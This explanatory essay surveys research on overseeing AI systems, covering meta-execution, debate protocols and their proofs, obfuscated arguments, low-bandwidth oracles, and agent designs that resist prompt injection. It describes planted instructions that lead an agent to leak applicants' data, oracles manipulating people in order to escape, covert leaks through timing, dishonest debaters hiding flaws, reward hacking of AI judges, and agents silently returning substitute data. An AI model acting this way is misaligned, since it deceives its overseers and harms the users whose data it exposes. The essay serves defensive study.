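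A group that needs dozens of questions to parse one sentence seems to fail that standard, but it doesn't have to be fast, because developers would use it only to train a model that answers in one step. Christiano pointed to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Such a program can search a small part of the possible games, train a network to imitate the results, and search again with the better network, so each round effectively looks further ahead.

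Yudkowsky replied that Go has an exact rule for who has won, which keeps the training directed at winning. A group that reviews code or arguments has no such rule, only the opinions its members eventually reach, so it can improve only as far as they could have by thinking longer. Christiano accepted this limit but didn't find it worrying, since he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. That expectation is more plausible for people who can read freely than for people who see only a few words at a time.

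Training can also be harder than the comparison with Go suggests. The model has to learn to answer the group's small questions as well as the original large one, and the small ones can be harder. A model might learn from examples to predict some property of a molecule, but a group that works out the same property step by step would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which is probably much harder to learn. If the group's members didn't know any quantum mechanics, they would have to discover it first.

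A group of overseers may not match ordinary AI if each input is small enough to be safe, and making the inputs large enough for the group to compete removes its protection. Designers could instead let an overseer read freely and filter out strange inputs beforehand, but the filter would have to read those inputs, making it the obvious target.

### Understanding that no member has

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the good intentions of a group's members can't guide a plan that none of them understands. This would apply even if the group took little time and few resources to run. He called Christiano's design a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so that the room as a whole gives fluent answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky added that if somebody used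 the room to order from a restaurant, the person inside couldn't express their own taste in food, because they wouldn't understand the order.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He considered workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working at the end of that day. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program. In that case, the program's goals would be the ones that mattered, and the workers couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or evil. These workers can each read for a whole day, so the objection applies more strongly to people who receive 100 bits.

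Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. In his view, systems become dangerous when some process inside them searches for results their designers wouldn't want. He planned to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning members could still carry out a harmful search together, which would bring back the original problem. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards bad behaviour, he answered that removing it was the goal.

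The two men therefore disagreed mostly about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without each person's part becoming mechanical. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that a long series of scientists working for a week each could probably make real progress, since each would have time to absorb what the earlier ones had learned. The commenter thought they couldn't do so with ten minutes each, and that the knowledge would then exist only in the system connecting them. Christiano answered that a group can divide up knowledge as well as work. Two people could each represent one constraint on a theory, while a third reasoned about "the theory that satisfies both" without holding either constraint in mind. He said he could imagine someone doubting this for overseers who receive fewer than 100 bits.

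He also suggested that a group might not need flashes of insight if it could generate many candidate solutions and evaluate them securely. But a wide search is likely to turn up candidates that fool the evaluator. This approach therefore depends on whether people who see only small pieces can evaluate a solution reliably, which is the same problem as spotting the unguarded delete function.

Christiano hoped that people would demonstrate this kind of divided reasoning on difficult tasks within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later, he said this had not happened. He saw reasonable progress on some easier physics problems but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

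He later added a note to his essay on security amplification, saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. Discussion of the idea faded, and a later search of LessWrong found only one passing reference to either "security amplification" or "meta-execution" in three years. Ought moved from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of evaluating an answer. The group no longer has to produce the answer, but if its verdict serves as the reward in training, the trained system can learn to exploit any gap in its evaluation.

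## Proofs that a judge can settle a debate by reading a few bits

Christiano's group relied on its members to notice a flaw, though each saw only fragments. Debate gives that job to an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, so that each can earn its reward by exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers have since proved that such a judge can settle a debate by reading only a few bits.

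### How a debate works

Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument, leaving out beaches and the weather, and a debater who abandons it, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses. If both sides argue as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they could have taken, much as one game between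 strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

Letting a judge settle a debate by reading a few bits works only if lying in the debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to show where that holds.

Irving and colleagues also wanted to limit what the judge sees. If a question comes with a picture too large for anyone to inspect, the debaters can show the judge small parts of it, provided they can't fake what they show. They also intended short statements to protect the judge. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to take over a person's judgment, so an attacker would need several, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. This defence fails if the first sentence is enough, and a single colon was enough to mislead some AI judges.

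### What a simple judge can decide

To estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat such programs as the practical ones.

Working alone, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system can give it a proof to check, it can solve those in NP, which seems to be a larger class. Replies, and replies to replies, let it solve still more problems. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the program can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be a very long time, because a computer with only 300 bits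 of memory can pass through 2^300 different states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Counting the primes below a large number is a problem of this kind. A computer can do it with little memory by testing one number at a time and keeping a running total, but there may be far too many numbers to test. In a debate, the judge has to test only one of those numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are below 8, and correctly says four, which commits her to three between 8 and 15. There are only two, so Bob disputes that half. Alice says that one of the three lies between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15, and Bob disputes those. She puts one at 12 or 13 and the other at 14 or 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice has to call one of them prime and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3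 × 5 and rules for Bob. If Alice's total for a range is false, her claim about at least one half of it must also be false. For the primes below 2^100, Bob would need 100 choices instead of four, and the judge would still do only some subtraction and one primality test.

However, Bob needs to know the true counts to choose the right half each time. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues described it as an analogy rather than a forecast of what AI systems could do.

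### Counting the bits a judge reads

The judge in that theorem may have to read the whole debate, which can be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the debate the judge needs to read.

A function f takes n input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1, and they may write as much as they like. The judge follows a fixed rule, reading one bit at a time from the input or the debate, and the bits it has already read determine which bit it reads next. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that such a judge can read while the honest side can always force the right verdict, whatever the other side writes.

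Their main method is cross-examination. It treats the computation of f as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The debaters and the judge know how the gates connect.

Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then writes the number of one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule. If they don't match, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, since she is arguing for 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

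If the true answer is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If the true answer is 1, she can't write 0 at the end without getting at least one gate wrong, because a circuit in which every gate follows from its inputs gives the true answer. Therefore

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where size is the number of gates.

Take a circuit with 2^20 gates. The number of the gate Bob points to takes 20 bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. Suppose Bob points to gate 700,000, an AND gate for which Alice wrote 1, and the judge finds that its inputs are 1 and 0. The gate should have given 0, so Bob wins. Alice has written more than a million bits, and the judge has read about one in 46,000 of the bits in the debate. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so for a circuit with 2^40 gates, about a trillion, the judge reads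 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also adapted an older technique in which the debaters trace a path back through the circuit from the final gate. Alice chooses which input to follow at some gates and Bob at others, until they reach an input bit. The judge reads the whole path, so the number of bits read depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path. If the million-gate circuit is 1,024 gates deep, the judge may have to read 1,025 bits instead of 23. For a shallow circuit, this technique can require slightly fewer bits than cross-examination.

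No method can do much better when the answer depends on every input bit. One example is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, since changing any bit changes the answer. A judge who reads ℓ bits, using each to decide where to look next, has fewer than 2^ℓ places where it could ever look. If there are fewer than n such places, the judge would never read some input bit in any debate. Alice and Bob could then write the same debate whether that bit is 0 or 1, with a different one of them honest in each case, and the judge would give the same verdict both times, which would be wrong in one case. So DQC(f) is at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million input bits. Letting the judge toss coins and make some mistakes lowers this limit by at most 3 bits.

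### Shrinking any judge

Cross-examination can also be applied to the judge's calculations. In an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge runs a polynomial-time program on everything the debaters wrote. Alice can add a gate-by-gate record of what that program would compute, and Bob can point to one error in the record. A new judge then checks only that place instead of running the program.

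This gives half of the paper's main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. The "/poly" means the judge may also use a polynomial-length string of advice, which can depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

The other half of the proof starts from a judge that reads only a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Across all possible debates, such a judge could read fewer than n^a different positions, so the debaters can skip every round it would never read. The designers can write its whole behaviour as a polynomial-size lookup table and supply the table as advice, much as Saunders suggested replacing a low-bandwidth overseer with a table of its responses.

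Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is, but their theorems are weaker than that. Twenty bits is the minimum for a function that depends on the whole input, and the maximum they prove depends on the size of the circuit that checks the original debate. If n is the length of the question in bits, the judge may need 43 bits when that circuit has n² gates and 63 when it has n³, which is still very few.

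No one has found a problem in NP that provably requires the judge to read more than about log₂ n bits. By the bound above, proving that a problem requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for any explicit problem is about 5n gates, and improving on it has been famously difficult in computer science.

Research on debates with very weak judges is much older than AI safety. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) describes earlier work by Condon and colleagues, in which a judge with a few coin tosses could decide any PSPACE problem after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This is consistent with the log₂ n minimum because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits that the judge reads from the question. Demirci and Say weakened the judge differently,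 giving it a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses. It could still judge debates about every problem in P, but without the coins it could handle only simple pattern matching.

### A proof about flags

Bob's 20-bit number flags a gate, and it is as long as a message naming one line in a million-line program. The judge needs only three more bits to confirm the flag. The proof therefore shows that the evidence an overseer needs to recognise the flaw also fits through the channel, which counting messages alone couldn't show. A false flag doesn't help Bob, because the judge checks the gate and finds nothing wrong.

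The evidence is so small because Alice has to write out her work in steps that the judge can check one at a time. In the program with the unguarded delete function, one step in her explanation of why deletion is safe would be "every caller checks permission." Bob could dispute that step and name a caller that doesn't. But nobody has a general method for turning a code review into steps as simple as gates, each with a table of correct answers.

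The proof doesn't address exploitation, because it assumes that the judge always applies a fixed rule correctly to the bits it reads and that no message can make it do anything else. This is reasonable for real gates, because three bits have only eight combinations and a person could check the judge's entire table for an AND gate in a minute. The assumption is much stronger when a "gate" is a sentence in an argument and the judge has to decide whether it follows from two others.

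Irving and colleagues worried that people might accept a false statement because they already believed it, whatever the opponent said. In experiments on mathematics tasks, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores kept gaining approval after its accuracy started to fall, and that debate could reduce the problem. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that extra rounds of debate helped in a similar way. These experiments suggest that an opponent may protect a fallible judge, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

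The 23 bits in the example are slightly fewer than the 27 or so with which Christiano felt fairly comfortable, which suggests that a channel narrow enough for him might still carry a useful flag. But his measure depends on how rarely a question would come up in a random process, while debate query complexity counts the bits the judge reads. The judge also needs a trustworthy description of the circuit, which the count leaves out. Listing the two inputs of each of the million gates would take about 42 million bits. The figure of 23 also depends on the size of the circuit, which has 2^20 gates in the example. With 2^25 gates the judge would read 28 bits, more than Christiano's figure.

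### When nobody can find the error

In the million-gate example, Bob can find Alice's error by working through the circuit himself, with about as much effort as she spent writing it out. In a PSPACE debate, he may need exponentially more time than any real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

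Expanding only the disputed part avoids this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. An AI reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The human judge only has to check which version is installed.

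This works when the reviewer knows which step to dispute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often keep the reviewer from knowing. They had been testing debate with people, using physics questions, and had introduced rules against several other tricks. One rule, an earlier form of cross-examination, let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had been saved earlier in the debate and didn't know what had happened since. This stopped debaters from changing what an earlier statement meant, but it didn't help against an argument that both sides knew was wrong when neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

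Their example from logic shows how to build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. She then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F." Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which because he can't settle A. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since in logic a false statement implies anything. If A is true, only the second claim is false.

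Alice can split each claim again with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A 10-bit message would identify it, so the channel is wide enough, but Bob doesn't know which message to send. If he guesses, the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and rule for Alice. The judge would have to check 512 claims at random to have an even chance of finding the false one.

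The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob says he suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 true claims. A judge who checks only a few claims won't be able to tell the two cases apart. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between a probability of 96% and one of about 100%.

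Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only claims the debaters could have verified with that power. When the debaters run in polynomial time, the theoretical limit on what debate can settle falls from PSPACE to a class called MA, which roughly covers claims with a proof short enough to write out in full and check with the help of coin tosses.

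### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate. Alice (the prover) still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob (the estimator) now estimates how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. That claim becomes the next question, and the process repeats until a person judges a small claim directly.

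Suppose Alice offers ten claims that must all be true for her conclusion to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can consistently say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the error.

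Alice can also earn points for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power and whose estimates she can't tell from the truth. So on average she can't gain much by finding mistakes in his estimates, and her remaining points depend on how often her original answer is right.

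An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε.

A majority of scientific studies can provide a stable argument. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, someone must overturn 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each positive study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If someone instead overturns one claim at random in a chain of ten that must all be true, each claim has a 1 in 10 chance of being overturned, and the chain always breaks, so ρ is 10.

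Even when all ten claims are true, a dishonest Bob can say that the conclusion is false and again give each claim 90%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each claim, so Alice can win very little from him. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for a chain with one hidden flaw, so rules that punished the dishonest Bob would also punish the honest one. The protocol therefore rejects both chains. In code review, this would mean turning down some good changes rather than approving bad ones.

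Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed before the rewards give a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

Besides stability, the guarantee requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every smaller claim she uses. She also can't split a question into many claims at once, because the bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide a flaw from him.

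The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

Barnes admired the technical work but argued in the same discussion that it doesn't solve the examples that led her and Christiano to describe the problem. She wrote that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was to avoid rejecting honest arguments as well. Prover-estimator debate still rejects honest arguments that work like the ten-claim chain, including proofs in which every step has to be right.

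Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that honest debaters can often use independent pieces of evidence instead. A coding system could supply many tests of a change, none decisive, rather than a chain of reasoning about every line. But someone has to judge whether the tests are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving also left open whether the protocol could train real models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with two small language models and found that it didn't produce truthful reasoning, though results from models that small are weak evidence about larger ones.

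The protocol also relies on the judge answering the last question correctly. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people systematically rated unpleasant claims as unlikely. Alice writes the claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could lead the debate to a question that the judge will get wrong. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

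## Answers limited to a fixed list or data type

A designer can restrict what a system writes by making it pick its answer from a fixed list. The debate proofs instead restrict what the judge reads, and the debaters can write as much as they like.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward by escaping. They also assume that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it, so the oracle will give that answer if it is available.

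Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list that its designers believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave no method for making that estimate, and it is as uncertain as Christiano's guess about where attacks begin.

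The oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time and dangerous together. Suppose the oracle has to say which of 16 companies' shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

R = (16 − r) / 15,

where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best company earns it 1 and the worst earns it 0, and then the episode ends.

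An answer from an approved list can still change what happens. If investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, the share price of almost any company it names will rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. They considered the worst questions to be ones where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

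The other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the designers hide its answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

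The two designs treat warnings differently. Suppose a company asks whether a code change will cause an outage. If the low-bandwidth oracle answers "yes" and engineers fix the change, no outage follows, and a reward based on events counts the warning as a mistake. The counterfactual oracle avoids this because it is scored only on answers that nobody read. But when nobody reads the answer, the company has to deploy the change and let any outage happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, which might make this unnecessary.

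### Four bits at a time

A choice from 16 answers carries 4 bits, so a hundred such choices can carry 400 bits, four times the amount that worried Christiano in a single message.

Even if every answer on the list has been checked, a combination of answers may be dangerous. With 16 possible answers per question, two questions allow 256 pairs, and ten allow about a trillion sequences. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of designers who trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

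Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy was to divide a question into parts that people can verify one at a time, settling the reward for each before asking the next. This rules out some useful warnings, such as pointing out a fault in a large program. An oracle could identify one line in a million with five answers from a list of 16, but the first answer would only narrow the fault to one sixteenth of the program, and nobody could confirm that without finding the fault.

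The 400-bit figure also excludes information sent through anything else the system controls, such as when it replies. If the system can choose which of 16 seconds to reply in, each 4-bit answer carries 8 bits. The security guarantees in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), for example, don't cover timing.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that even a very low bit count may not limit the harm. The confinement problem dates from 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a program that processes a customer's confidential data and sends a bill to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak one fact rather than another, a capable agent can choose the most damaging fact, such as whether a customer has a particular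 illness. If the recipient can guess which fact the agent would choose, one bit is enough to leak it.

By this argument, a cap on bits limits the harm only if the sender doesn't choose strategically, the two sides can't settle on the same damaging fact, or the cap is too low to convey that fact. Designers can often set the cap that low if an attacker needs thousands of records, but hardly ever if the attacker needs one yes-or-no answer.

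Schroeder de Witt wrote about leaks to an accomplice, but an overseer who acts on answers has a similar problem. A list of allowed answers for code reviewers has to include "approve", which takes one bit and is the answer that someone hiding a back door wants.

### An alarm needs its own entry

A fixed list can also leave out the true answer. Suppose the company's review form accepts "approve", "reject" and eight fault codes, none of which covers tampering. A system that notices somebody has tampered with the tests can't report it. Answering "reject" would stop the change, but the engineers would look for a fault in the wrong place. Armstrong and O'Rourke's list includes a blank answer, but a blank could mean that the oracle doesn't know, that the question makes no sense, or that something is badly wrong.

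Adding an entry to the list increases bandwidth very little. Going from 16 possible answers to 17 raises the capacity from 4 bits per question to 4.09, which adds about 9 bits over a hundred questions.

Rewarding the new answer sensibly is harder. In the shares example, "something is wrong with this question" has no rank at the end of the week. If the designers give it a reward of zero, an oracle that maximises reward will never choose it. If they give it 0.6, the oracle will choose it whenever it is unsure, because a random guess earns only 0.5 on average. Somebody has to investigate the alarms and reward the true ones, which requires evidence from outside the channel.

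### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Most recent tests of restricted answers deal with a well-behaved model that reads hostile text, a more ordinary danger than the hostile superintelligence in the theory of oracles. AI agents read emails, web pages and bug reports that anyone can write, and many of them can also send messages or spend money.

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing this work between two models: a reader that handles untrusted content but has no tools, and an actor that has the tools but never sees the content. In the strictest version, the reader's output is stored in a variable that the actor cannot read, much like an unopened pointer in meta-execution. The actor can write "send #1 to the customer" without knowing what #1 contains, and ordinary software inserts the text just before sending it.

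*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this general kind and works through ten applications. In one example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the reader opens each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker can cause a hostile file to be counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice, but the file can't make the agent send any other file.

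In another design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a model turns each customer's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so instructions planted in the company's data can't affect it. However, it wrongly turns away customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee. The researchers reasoned through these cases without measuring how often the agents succeed.

Sealed variables don't work when the actor's next step depends on their contents. For example, an agent can't fix a bug without knowing what the bug is. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tried a compromise in which the reader can pass on numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They built an ordinary and a restricted version of each of three agents and attacked both versions.

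For the shopping agent, the reader scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The actor sees the median scores and the number of reviews. For the calendar agent, the reader converts the other person's emails into a list of hourly time slots.

The bug-fixing agent needs a much longer form. Its reader reads the bug report and picks one of 52 kinds of bug and one of three sizes of repair. It then lists suspicious regions of code, giving each a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that isn't given the report writes three repair plans from this form. A judge that has read the report picks one of the plans by number.

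The restricted versions blocked every attack. The shopping and calendar agents did as well as before, but the bug fixer repaired 81 of 180 bugs instead of 123. The shopping result may overstate how well the method preserves performance. Jacob and colleagues added model-written reviews to an existing test in which the agent has to find a product with the requested features and price, which it could probably do without reading any reviews.

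The bug fixer's form can carry a lot of information. In a program with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, specifying one region of code takes 35 bits. A form that lists five regions takes about 182 bits, well above Christiano's 100 bits. The form is still hard to exploit because those bits can only represent places and categories.

Data types differ in how much information they can carry, and a whole number with no upper limit could encode the full text of a letter. Jacob and colleagues limited the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ranks types by capacity, from yes-or-no values up through fixed lists to free text. A security rule can then let the actor use a yes-or-no value from an untrusted email but block a sentence from the same email.

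The form's 52 kinds of bug include "security issue", but that label describes a problem in the code. The form has no entry for a bug report that contains planted instructions, so a reader that detected them had no way to pass that on to the actor. The attack tests also counted only cases where the instructions were followed. Jacob and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could still mislead the actor by getting the reader to fill in the form with irrelevant information.

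### A hundred characters of free text

If a form leaves out too much, the reader could send a very short note instead. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Twin Agent* with a reader that sees everything, including the actor's work so far. At each step, the reader may send the actor a hint of up to a fixed number of characters. The hint only has to supply what the actor needs next, not summarise the whole bug report. A separate check looks for planted instructions in each hint, and the actor's own instructions warn it to treat hints as background information.

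The table compares these hints with the forms that Jacob and colleagues used. Its last two rows come from Hu and colleagues, who also tested an actor that receives nothing from the reader. The first number in each pair is for an unprotected agent.

| Task | What the reader can send | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores per review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
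| Scheduling | A list of time slots | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | Kind of bug, size of repair, places in the code | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| Fixing bugs | Hints of up to 100 characters | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |
| Fixing bugs | Nothing | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% |

In the last row, the actor was totally isolated. It could read and edit the program but had no information about what was wrong with it, and it fixed nothing. A few short hints raised its performance to that of an unprotected agent.

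Hu and colleagues then wrote attacks designed to get past the hint limit, unlike those in the table. They took complete control of the reader, which the design allows for, and had it pass on hints optimised to mislead the actor. Malicious hints got past the check in 57 of 232 runs. In most of those runs the actor compared the hints with the code and still found the real bug, but in 11 it carried out the attacker's instruction. When they repeated those 11 runs five times each, none of the attacks worked again. The successes evidently depended partly on luck, but an attacker who can file thousands of bug reports doesn't need a reliable method.

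Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters and then removed it. With longer hints, the actor fixed more bugs, and attacks on it succeeded more often. This is close to a direct measurement of the trade-off behind the conjecture, but the experiment was small, with 20 bugs for each limit and ten attempts to find a successful attack. It also shows the trade-off only for an actor with extra defences.

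A hundred characters of ordinary English carry about 100 bits, but an attacker who can use any keyboard character in any order can send up to about 660 bits in the same length. The 100-character limit applies to each hint separately, so over thirty steps the reader could send 3,000 characters.

### Writing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted content away from the actor's decisions. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program to carry it out. A reader with no tools handles untrusted content while the program runs. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a step that breaks a rule, such as emailing private data to somebody who isn't allowed to see it. Untrusted content can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't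 add a new one.

This protection can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Hu and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 30.9%, while an unprotected agent using the same model completed 61.9%. They gave CaMeL three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, which accounts for about four percentage points of the difference.

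*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because every step of the program had to be chosen before anyone had seen the data, and the data then required a step the program didn't include.

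In some of these failures, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones without reporting the problem. The agent that had asked for the data could then carry on without noticing, because it had written its program before receiving the reply.

In one of the programs that Peters-Gill and colleagues published, the reader must set a yes-or-no flag for whether it has enough information to answer. But the rest of the program uses the reader's written answer and has no branch for "no". The flag therefore has no effect unless the software running the program handles that case.

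Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants. Somebody had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the records without its planner seeing them, and the coordinating agent had its own reader summarise them. CaMeL had worked up to this point, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handles messages. The third agent treated the whole request as an order from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as messaging Julie.

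The remedy split every request into two parts, a written instruction and a separate slot for sealed data. The coordinating agent has to write something like "send the provided content to the recipient" and put the summary in the slot. In 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate slot. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so these attacks were probably too weak to show much about the strongest models.

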